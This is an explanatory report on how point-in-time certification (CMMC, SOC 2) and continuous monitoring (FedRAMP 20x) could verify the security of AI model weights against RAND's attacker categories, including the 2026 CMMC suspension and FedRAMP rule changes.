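# Point-in-time security assessment versus continuous monitoring: which could verify the protection of AI model weights?

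## What is being certified, and who is the attacker?

In security certification, an outside party checks an organisation's defences against a written standard and records whether they meet it. Governments and large customers rely on it because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves. The US Department of Defense uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors who handle its sensitive information, and US federal agencies buy cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). Policymakers and security researchers now want similar assurance about AI developers, whose most valuable asset, their model weights, is a set of files that a foreign intelligence service might try to copy.

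A standard is made up of controls, which are individual security measures such as two-factor login or the regular review of access logs. An assessor, either a person or a firm, checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and looking at the systems. If the findings are good enough, the organisation receives a certificate recording that it met the standard. An authorisation is an official's decision to permit a system's use after reading the assessor's findings and accepting the remaining risk. The official may grant it knowing that some controls are still missing.

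Findings also differ in the time they cover. Accountants who examine the controls of service companies, such as cloud providers, write two types of SOC 2 report. In a Type 1 report, they give an opinion on the controls as of a specified date, and in a Type 2 report, they give an opinion on a specified period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). A Type 1 auditor can assess the controls' design and implementation, but only a Type 2 auditor can attest that they worked, according to KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*. Even a Type 2 auditor examines a past period and tests samples from it, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes.

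A point-in-time assessment examines security controls over days or weeks, and its result stays valid for years. Continuous monitoring collects and reviews security evidence repeatedly between assessments, at a stated frequency and largely by automated means. Real certification regimes combine the two but differ in which they rely on more. CMMC's three-year cycle includes a yearly signed affirmation by a company official that the company still meets the requirements, and FedRAMP's monitoring includes periodic assessments by an outside assessor.

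### Three claims that a check may support

A good result can support three claims: that the required controls are in place, that those controls would stop the stated attacker, and that nobody has already got in.

Suppose an AI developer's standard requires two-factor login and a weekly review of access logs. The assessor watches an engineer log in with a password and a code sent by text message, then reads three months of signed log reviews. The stated attacker, however, is an intelligence service that can intercept text messages, and it has been logging in as the engineer since the spring. It uses the correct password and code and connects from a machine in the same city, so the reviewers have taken its sessions for the engineer's own. The assessor has made no mistake, and the certificate is accurate because both controls are in place, but they have not kept the attacker out.

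Each claim needs different evidence. Settings, documents and interviews can show that controls are in place. The claim that those controls would stop an attacker is meaningless until the attacker is specified, since a text-message login that would stop a teenager guessing passwords might not stop someone more capable. The claim that nobody has got in is the hardest to establish, because the evidence is a search that found nothing, and a skilled intruder tries to avoid detection.

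The value of a clean search depends on how likely the search was to find an intruder who was there. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of an intruder before the search. If the search would catch nine intruders in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would catch three in ten, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent. A state attacker who knows how the search works can push its detection rate towards the lower figure.

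### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training, and whoever copies them can run the model. Training takes vast amounts of data and computing power, as well as unpublished techniques, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research institute RAND (2024). The study cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who has the weights needs none of this. The thief must still pay to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief must also know the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

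The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A customer uses a model through the developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that whoever holds the weights can also remove the developer's safety training.

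Theft of weights differs from distillation, in which a rival asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a warning from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI that Chinese companies were doing this to American models. RAND counts distillation among the ways to obtain a model's abilities, since the result mimics the original. But the rival uses the model as a customer and doesn't need its weights, so guarding the files that store them does not prevent distillation.

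Most of what security teams do after a break-in assumes that the damage can be repaired. They isolate infected machines, change passwords and rebuild from backups, and most of the damage stops growing once the intruder is out. An incident at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, roughly followed this pattern. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 led the company to find that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. The route had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had taken any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, they would still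 have had them after Anthropic closed the route, although closing it would have protected the next model.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

RAND considered theft of leading models easier to notice or prevent because the files run to terabytes. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at a steady 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office connection, and about three months if the intruder keeps to one megabit per second to avoid attention. But RAND also observed that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, which is long enough to finish even the slower transfer.

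Discovering a theft late is still useful, because the developer can close the hole before training its next model and governments can prepare for misuse. A stolen model also loses commercial value as better ones appear. But stolen weights, like stolen personal records, cannot be recovered, and the model keeps working for as long as someone pays to run it, whereas a stolen card number stops working once the customer replaces it. The claim that nobody has got in therefore matters more for weights than for most systems, and it matters early, before the attacker has finished copying them.

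### RAND's five categories of attacker

An assessor needs a description of the stated attacker to judge whether controls would stop them. The most commonly used description comes from a 2024 RAND study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind them. The matching security levels, SL1 to SL5, describe the protection needed to withstand each category.

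| Category | Who it includes | People and time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | SL2 |
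| OC3 | Major criminal groups, terrorist organisations, industrial spies; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, legitimate access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | SL4 |
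| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

By RAND's definition, the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a developer of valuable models has to treat them as routine. An OC5 attacker is patient and has a dedicated team that can tailor its research to a single target. That team can also read the published standard and plan around the controls in it.

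RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates in OC3 because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the necessary measures only partly overlap. The insiders in this category, such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher, act without a state's help. They have far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but they have access to sensitive systems. SL2 does not account for insiders at all, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

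An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service poses a different threat from a resentful one. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, experts estimated how likely a single operation in each category would be to succeed with each of 38 methods of attack. They put the odds of bribing staff or otherwise winning their cooperation at 60 to 80 per cent in both OC3 and OC4 and above 80 per cent in OC5. They put the odds of getting an agent hired at no more than 20 per cent in OC3, 40 to 60 per cent in OC4 and above 80 per cent in OC5. A system that meets SL3 may therefore protect well against a resentful engineer and still fail against one planted by a state.

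These percentages are for a target with the ordinary defences of an average technology company, roughly SL1. "Success" means a real step towards the weights, which may fall well short of stealing them. RAND described the scores as a rough centre of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed about OC4 and OC5, the categories that matter most here.

### What a security level promises

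The levels are worded cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations" by leading cyber powers, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". A defence that stops most attempts can still fail if attempts are frequent. If it stops nine in ten and the attempts are independent, attackers who try ten times have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

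RAND also listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum for each level. The lists are cumulative and call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, a level RAND judged unattainable in 2024. The experts disagreed sharply about whether the lists for the higher levels would be enough. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An assessor could therefore confirm that every SL4 measure was in place and still have only a contested basis for saying that they would stop a state.

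The team sizes in RAND's scheme probably now overstate how many people an attack requires. CyberScoop, reporting on Anthropic's September 2026 study of misuse, wrote that AI has removed the skill advantage that once set state hackers apart from lone criminals. The categories partly allow for this because they describe operations "comparable to" a team of a given size, so a small gang with good AI tools would fall into a higher category. But AI does not give the gang legal cover, control of a telephone network or an agent on the developer's staff.

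Later work has kept the scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the five categories unchanged and extends them to the protection of research ideas. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to turn the top level, SL5, into a technical standard, with over 50 participants from AI companies, government and the chip and data-centre industries. A standard followed in 2026.

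The scale has also become the usual way to describe developers' security. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews, saying that RAND had conducted them without access to its internal systems. If so, the reviewers could not have inspected the controls directly, and their rating is an informed outside estimate. Yet Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about the most capable attackers. Faisal reports that the company's own August 2026 risk report put sophisticated insiders and state attackers who chain together unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

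RAND's benchmarks include requirements from regimes that issue certificates and authorisations, but RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a compliance regime, and nobody earns a certificate by meeting them. The SL3 list includes the security requirements that US defence contractors must meet and, as a future step, the highest level of CMMC. The SL4 list includes FedRAMP's "High" standard. Each is one entry among dozens, alongside measures such as special hardware for every outside connection to the weights and repeated attempts by the developer's own testers to steal the weights.

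## How does a three-year security assessment work?

About 200,000 private companies supply the US Department of Defense, and many keep sensitive government information on their own computers. Much of it is controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but cannot be made public. Since 2017, contractors who hold it have had to follow SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but for years the Pentagon mostly took their word that they did. In 2019, its Inspector General reported that contractors were not applying the requirements consistently. The Pentagon responded by creating CMMC, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

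The first two of CMMC's three levels add a check on whether contractors have taken the security measures the government already required, but they add no new measures.

| Level | What the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110, from SP 800-171 | The company itself or, if the information is defence-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
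| 3 | Critical controlled unclassified information | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | A government team, every three years |

At every level, a company official must also sign the yearly affirmation. The table shows the programme as designed, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside and government assessments as contract conditions, so for now contractors mostly assess themselves.

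### From 110 requirements to a score

The 110 requirements include limiting who can log in, training staff, and fixing software flaws. A companion NIST document breaks them into 320 assessment objectives, narrower statements that an assessor can judge true or false. Before the assessment, the company writes a system security plan that describes the systems in scope and how it meets each requirement. The assessors cannot complete their work without an up-to-date plan.

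For a Level 2 certificate, the company hires an assessment firm, which must assign at least three certified assessors. They examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected security measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. To check log review, for example, they might read the policy and some past reviews, ask an analyst what would count as suspicious, and watch the analyst find a particular login in the system. The policy alone would show only what the company intends, so the assessors use the demonstration to check that the system and the analyst can do the job, at least on that day and with an assessor watching.

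A requirement is "met" only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective under it. Draft policies do not count as evidence. But under the federal scoring rule, eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, assessors must also treat a requirement as met if the company has described a lasting exception to it in the security plan, or if it has a temporary deficiency and can show progress in fixing it. A company with a perfect score may therefore have some security measures that do not fully work.

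The Level 2 score starts at 110, and the assessors subtract points for each unmet requirement. They subtract five points if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if its effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. Two-factor login is one of two requirements that can earn partial credit. A company loses five points if no users have it and three if only administrators and remote users do. The possible deductions add up to far more than 110, so a company with a security plan and nothing else would score minus 203.

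Under the rule, the score measures "implementation status", meaning whether the required controls are in place. The weights also reflect a judgment about which gaps are most dangerous, but a five-point gap counts for the same five points whether the threat is a criminal gang or an intelligence service. The assessors don't search for intruders. They confirm that the company monitors its systems for attacks, as SP 800-171 requires. If that monitoring has missed an intruder, a Level 2 assessment is unlikely to find them.

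The score also covers only the systems that handle the protected information. Many companies keep these systems in a separate, closely guarded part of the network to make the assessment smaller, which is often good security practice. But an AI developer certified on the same terms could pass on the strength of one well-defended cluster while copies of the weights sat on research machines outside the assessed part of the network. A customer or regulator would therefore need to know where every copy was before relying on the certificate.

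### Gaps, certificates and yearly signatures

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the programme, allows a company to pass without meeting all 110 requirements. A company that scores at least 88, or 80 per cent, receives a conditional status if the rule allows its gaps to wait. It then has 180 days to close them, and a second assessment must confirm that it has done so. Otherwise, the conditional status expires and the Pentagon can use the usual remedies under the contract.

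The company can win contracts in the meantime, because the contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025) permits a conditional status at Levels 2 and 3 for up to 180 days. This is a reasonable compromise for a supplier missing only minor controls, but it would be riskier for model weights. Even an intruder who took three months to send the weights out would finish in half the time allowed for repairs.

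A final certificate is valid for three years. If the company first held a conditional status, the three years run from the date of that status. Each year a company official must enter a new affirmation in a Pentagon database, or the status lapses, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. (The Trump administration uses the name Department of War, although Congress has not acted on the change.) The affirmation relies on the company's word that the controls are in place.

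The False Claims Act gives that word some weight because it allows the government to recover money from companies that knowingly or recklessly make false statements to get paid. In *Update on the CMMC Pause*, the security company Hive Systems cites two recent settlements over cybersecurity compliance, $4.6 million from MORSE Corp and $875,000 from Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that liability comes from the false certification itself, whether or not anyone breaks in. The law therefore gives officials a strong reason not to sign what they know to be untrue, but it does much less about a server that somebody misconfigured in the second year without the official's knowledge.

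The Pentagon can also send its own assessors between certificates. If they find that the company no longer meets the requirements, their results override its existing status, according to a copy of the regulation on the trade website CustomsMobile. These assessments come from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a government team that had assessed 357 organisations by October 2024. It typically plans each assessment with the company three to six months ahead. The notice gives honest companies time to gather their evidence, but it also means the team sees them when they are best prepared. An intruder who could read the company's email would also learn the date and could stay quiet until the assessors left.

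### Level 3 and the advanced attacker

Level 3 is for contractors whose information states are most likely to target. To apply, a company must already have a perfect Level 2 score for the systems concerned. The government team then checks 24 further requirements, each worth one point. The Pentagon chose them from the 35 in another NIST publication, SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to defend against "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers who try to stay in a network for a long time. The 24 requirements include hunting for signs of intruders and, at least once a year, a penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

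This brings CMMC closer to showing that the controls would stop the stated attacker, because the people who wrote the list had that attacker in mind. Threat hunting also produces some evidence about whether anyone has got in. But the government team is still checking whether the company has met the 24 requirements. Whether meeting them would defeat a foreign intelligence service depends on how well NIST wrote them and whether the Pentagon was right to leave out the other 11.

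RAND's security levels suggest that an AI developer with a perfect result at CMMC's highest level, Level 3, would still need a good deal more to claim protection from a state, because that level is only one item on RAND's list for SL3.

### What happens between assessments

Most of the evidence about contractors' real security comes from checks on what the companies reported about themselves. A 2022 review by the Pentagon's Inspector General found that all 10 of the research contractors it examined were violating the NIST requirements, according to CSIS. Jacob Hill, a director at the cybersecurity firm Summit Seven, said in GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon's CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* that when contractors reported high scores, government assessors would conclude that the true scores were 100 or 150 points lower. A contractor claiming a perfect 110 would then actually score between 10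 and minus 40. Hill described a pattern rather than an average, and the 10 contractors are a small sample, but both accounts fit the Inspector General's earlier finding.

Emil Sayegh, chief executive of the compliance firm CyberSheath, told MeriTalk in *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future* that companies overrate themselves mostly because they do not understand the standard, so dishonesty may not be the main cause. The Cyber AB, the non-profit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, admits in its *Response to the DoW's "Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden" RFI* (2026) that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since security staff who report a failing to their managers may be reporting their own poor performance.

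These cases show that self-assessment is unreliable. They provide less evidence about how quickly a company's security declines after it passes an outside assessment, which matters more for a three-year certificate. Contractors have been earning Level 2 certificates from assessment firms in significant numbers only since early 2025, so there is little record to study yet.

The Cyber AB, whose whole business is CMMC, found it hard to manage system changes and routine security work after passing its own government assessment. New equipment, cloud services or software could alter the boundary that the assessors had checked, or open unmonitored routes to the protected information, unless it controlled each change strictly. Weekly log reviews, vulnerability scans and quarterly access reviews took considerable staff effort despite automation. Network diagrams and inventories needed constant updating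 as equipment changed and people came and went. Configuration drift ordinarily begins in these ways, though the Cyber AB does not report that any of this led to a breach or put it out of compliance.

CMMC requires a company that significantly alters a certified system to hire an assessment firm to repeat the whole Level 2 assessment, even if the certificate has two years left. According to the Cyber AB, the cost discourages companies from modernising their systems and even from improving their security. An AI developer would face this problem often, since it regularly adds computing clusters and rebuilds the software that trains and serves its models. It could pay for repeated assessments, delay useful changes, or persuade itself that a change was not significant.

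The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to allow "delta" assessments, covering only what has changed, and to let assessment firms monitor companies continuously between certificates. Companies that could show automated monitoring of their settings, software flaws and individual machines would face less assessment or reporting. The Cyber AB also proposes tests by outside attackers to confirm that controls work. Delta assessments and monitoring would help to show that controls were still in place in the second and third years, and the tests would provide some evidence that the controls could stop an attacker. These proposals address real weaknesses, but they would also bring work to the firms that the Cyber AB accredits.

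### Why the Pentagon suspended outside assessments

The Pentagon began requiring self-assessments in new contracts on 10 November 2025. Phase II, planned for a year later, would require many contractors to get a certificate from an outside firm, and Level 3 requirements would follow in 2027. As Phase II approached, objections grew that there were too few assessors and that the process cost small companies too much.

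GAO reported in March 2026 that there had been 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, while the Pentagon expected firms to carry out 4,452 assessments in the programme's fourth year. If every assessor worked full-time in a team of three, each team would have to complete about 21 assessments that year. GAO criticised the Pentagon for having no documented plan for a shortage. Officials said they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose.

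Assessment capacity was growing, however. By August 2026 the Cyber AB counted more than 110 firms and 1,100 assessors, which would reduce the load to about one assessment a month for each team. Contractors had obtained about 2,000 certificates since early 2025, whereas the Pentagon had forecast a total of only 808 assessments by outside firms in the programme's first two years. The assessors had therefore kept up with early demand, although the busiest years were still to come.

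Cost estimates vary because they include different things. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessment firm and most of the rest would cover preparation and staff time. It left out the cost of the security measures because contractors were already supposed to have them. The Small Business Administration included those costs and put the total at up to $594,000. If the two estimates are comparable, the assessment, including preparation and staff time, accounts for about a sixth of that total.

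On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase II of CMMC and set up a task force to review the programme within 60 days. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote in the suspension memorandum that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (Ramish and Prince, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, 2026). She also cited prohibitive costs and severe shortages of assessors. The Pentagon told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments and Level 3 assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II*, 2026).

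Contractors must still follow SP 800-171, assess themselves, sign the yearly affirmation and report security incidents within 72 hours. The government team continues to assess selected companies. Egan, Leiter and colleagues argue in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* that the legal risk from a false score has, if anything, increased, because the Pentagon now relies mainly on what companies report about themselves.

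In September, Davies, the chief information officer, gave a broader reason for reform. "Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies told a conference, describing compliance as a check of where a company stands at one moment. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that Davies wanted continuous checks that kept pace with the threat. Some specialists agree. Tyler Fordham, who runs offensive security at Dark Wolf, told MeriTalk that CMMC had often led companies to work on their paperwork more than their security. Leslie Beavers, formerly the Pentagon's principal deputy chief information officer, suggested to GovCIO Media that the government could scan the public-facing side of contractors' systems and compare the results with their signed self-assessments. Beavers thought this would provide 80 or 90 per cent of the assurance needed. An outside scan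 could reveal an unpatched web server, but little about an engineer with too much access or an intruder using a stolen password.

So far the suspension has not made the checks more frequent. At Level 2, a contractor that would have faced an outside assessment every three years now assesses itself on the same schedule, which makes the check less independent. Davies's criticism of point-in-time assessment may be right, but it supports checking more often, which the Pentagon could do while keeping the outside assessors.

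The programme's defenders mainly argue that assessments should be independent. Katie Arrington, who led the Pentagon's creation of CMMC and later served as its acting chief information officer, wrote in Defense One's *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* that contractors had been able simply to promise that they followed the rules, and that adversaries had noticed. Arrington would keep the standard but apply it more precisely, because two subcontractors doing nearly the same work can face different assessments depending on how an official labels their data. The Cyber AB argues that outside firms must do the assessments because the government cannot build a large enough team and self-assessment has already failed. Austin Berglas, a former FBI cyber official now at the security firm BlueVoyant, would rather subsidise small companies than weaken the assessment.

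Many of these defenders have a professional or financial stake in assessments, but the assessment industry is divided. In *Reforming CMMC RFI*, the assessment firm Redspin supported the pause, saying that the certification model could not scale to the more than 100,000 companies that needed it. That objection would matter little for AI, because only a handful of developers hold the most capable models, and they could afford a far longer and more expensive assessment than a small machine shop could.

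The Pentagon had asked contractors and others for their views, and Davies said in September that more than half of over 1,100 responses favoured the pause. On 26 October, Federal News Network published an investigation that questioned the reasons for the pause. *CMMC Pause*, by Hive Systems, describes the findings. Internal Pentagon summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of outside assessments, but it was one expense among several.

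The two accounts are compatible, since a small manufacturer may welcome any delay and still spend most of its compliance budget on measures that SP 800-171 has required for years. But if most of the burden comes from the standard itself, suspending the outside check removes only a small part of it, and the Pentagon loses the check it used to learn whether the rest of the money had produced working controls.

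A day later, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, these included clearer guidance for assessors, better labelling of protected information, credit for work done under other security standards and new deadlines for closing some gaps. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form and moving to the third revision of SP 800-171, which NIST issued in May 2024. CMMC still uses the second, from 2020. No decision on these options had become public by early December 2026.

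## How does continuous monitoring work?

A system can stop meeting a requirement soon after it passes an assessment, and organisations use continuous monitoring to find out before the next one. US federal practice follows a guide from NIST, SP 800-137 (2011), which uses "continuous" loosely to mean that an organisation assesses its controls and risks often enough to support decisions about risk. Checking firewall settings every hour and staff training every year could both qualify. The guide includes criteria for choosing how often to check each control.

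Outsiders can't tell how long a fault could last just from an AI developer's claim that it monitors its systems continuously. They would also need to know the interval between checks and the deadline for acting on a failure. FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, publishes both.

FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and each federal agency then decides whether to authorise its own use of them. Providers can follow one of two paths. The older path, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's main catalogue of controls. FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, relies much more on automated evidence. On both paths, services fall into classes from A, the entry level, to D, for the most sensitive uses. Classes B, C and D roughly match what FedRAMP used to call low, moderate and high.

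### Monthly scans and a yearly assessment

On the Rev5 path, providers have traditionally sent FedRAMP and their agency customers two sets of files every month. One contains the results of automated scans of operating systems, databases, web applications and settings. The other is an updated list of open weaknesses, which FedRAMP calls a plan of action and milestones. Providers had 30 days to deal with a high-risk weakness, according to Litoborski (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x Just Closed the Cadence Gap. CSPs Have Months, Not Years*.

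An independent firm also assesses the service every year. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists the controls the firm must examine each time, including account management, log review and incident handling. The firm must also re-examine anything that failed the year before. The remaining controls need an outside check only once every three years, although FedRAMP recommends checking all of them annually. Outside checks of those controls might therefore be no more frequent than under CMMC.

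In June 2026, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning used by most Rev5 providers "insufficient", responding to a new order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that federal agencies fix dangerous flaws faster. FedRAMP brought forward its new rules on finding and fixing weaknesses from June 2027 to 7 December 2026. Providers that miss the deadline can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will tell all agencies about the plan. After that date, it will revoke the certification of any service that does not follow the rules.

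The new rules also widen what providers must look for. According to FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), the program's earlier guidance concentrated on software flaws listed in public catalogues. Now a "vulnerability" can be any weakness, including a written description of a control that no longer matches the system.

| What the provider checks | Class B | Class C | Class D | Status |
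|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of machines, 20x path | 7 days | 3 days | No interval yet | Mandatory |
| State of machines, Rev5 path | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | Mandatory for C and D |
| Everything that is not a machine, such as procedures | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | Mandatory |
| Weaknesses in a sample of similar machines | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day | Recommended |
| Weaknesses in anything likely to drift | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days | Recommended |
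| Weaknesses in everything else | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month | Recommended |

A Rev5 provider in the highest class must check the state of its machines at least once a month, while a 20x provider one class lower must do so at least every three days. A customer can therefore tell little about how quickly a FedRAMP-certified provider would notice a change without knowing whether it was certified under Rev5 or 20x.

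### How FedRAMP 20x differs

FedRAMP 20x describes results, called Key Security Indicators, that the provider must demonstrate, rather than listing controls. For example, one indicator is that each user or device can reach only the resources it needs. A May 2026 draft cut the number of indicators from 60 to 46, though FedRAMP warned in its *Changelog* (2026) that more than 150 other rules also applied.

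The provider decides how to achieve each result and how to measure it, then repeats the measurement on a schedule. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for the pilot, calls this persistent validation. The pilot had the same maximum intervals between measurements as the current rules. If a measurement fails, the provider must treat the failure as a vulnerability.

FedRAMP also tries to stop applicants from submitting old evidence. Under its certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026), the provider must have checked the contents of its application within the previous seven days, and for Class C an independent firm must have completed its assessment within the previous three months.

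Certified providers used to request approval for significant changes. Under the new rules they send a notice instead, and the requirements vary by category of change. FedRAMP also recommends that they automatically test samples of anything new or significantly altered. This would suit an AI developer that adds computing clusters every few months much better than CMMC's requirement for a whole new assessment. But an outside assessor may not examine a badly designed cluster until months after it has started handling weights.

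FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires providers to supply an Ongoing Certification Report at least every three months, covering the whole period since the last one. Agencies can all follow the service through this report instead of each asking for their own, and it replaces much of the monthly paperwork.

### One indicator, from rule to evidence

Configuration drift occurs when a system's settings gradually depart from the state that assessors checked. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the configuration of machines to be "managed using automation and persistently reviewed for drift".

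Suppose a Class C provider on the 20x path has 200 servers, each with a firewall that should accept connections only from a single gateway. The provider installs the approved firewall rules from a master file. It writes a script that retrieves the live rules for every server from the cloud platform and compares them with the file. A second script tries to connect from an unapproved machine, because a firewall rule can be present and still fail to block anything. FedRAMP also uses firewalls to distinguish "verification", which confirms that the rules are in place, from "validation", which confirms that they block traffic. A provider must supply evidence of both.

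If an engineer opens a port on one server on Monday to fix a fault and forgets to close it, the provider's engineers receive an alert by Thursday that the server differs from the file, because the scripts must run at least every three days. Over the three-year life of a CMMC certificate, the scripts would run at least 365 times.

The provider must then evaluate the failure. Its engineers work out whether an attacker could reach the port from the internet, whether an attacker could probably exploit it, and how much harm this would do to agencies. Depending on the class, they have between two and 14 days from detection to finish, according to Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement*. The repair time runs from the evaluation and depends on the answers. For Class C, FedRAMP recommends these limits:

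| Potential harm to agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 (most severe) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

Class D providers have only 12 hours for the most urgent cases. In every class, the provider can meet the limit by reducing the danger enough to lower its rating and finishing the repair later. The engineers in the example would close the port, but a provider waiting for a software supplier's patch might first disconnect the affected server from the internet.

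Agencies and FedRAMP hear about the failure later. In the pilot, providers had to include persistent validation results in their vulnerability reports. At the yearly assessment, the independent firm examines the scripts. It should read the code, confirm that it covers all 200 servers and test whether it would detect an open port. FedRAMP tells assessors not to rely only on documents or screenshots. The provider must also treat a broken script as a vulnerability, so if the script crashed, the provider cannot count a week without alerts as a clean result.

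Like a three-year certificate, these checks provide evidence that the required controls are in place, but the evidence is much more recent. The second script also provides some evidence that the firewall works, at least against the connections the script attempts.

Under the rules, providers "should" meet the repair limits, whereas they "must" meet most of the intervals for checking machines. Yet in its June notice, FedRAMP described the repair limits as maximums and urged providers to work much faster. Some companies have objected that they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, answered that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026).

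### Where the programme stands

FedRAMP tested the 20x approach in two pilots. The first, for less sensitive services, produced 12 authorisations by September 2025. The second ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and tried the indicators at the moderate level. It drew 14 qualifying submissions, and nine services had received authorisations by 27 April, according to a review by FedRAMP (2026). Providers could build the automated checks into their existing tools, and participants said they no longer had to rush through paperwork before an audit. Assessors liked the close contact with providers but were unsure how deeply or widely to test. FedRAMP concluded that assessors needed more guidance.

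On 24 June 2026 FedRAMP published its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which turned the pilot into a regular programme and updated the Rev5 path. According to FedRAMP's timetable, the rules on shared reports have applied to new 20x applicants since July and will apply to existing 20x providers from January 2027, with a grace period tied to their next independent assessment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the rules also replaced a one-hour deadline for reporting any security incident with deadlines that vary by class and severity.

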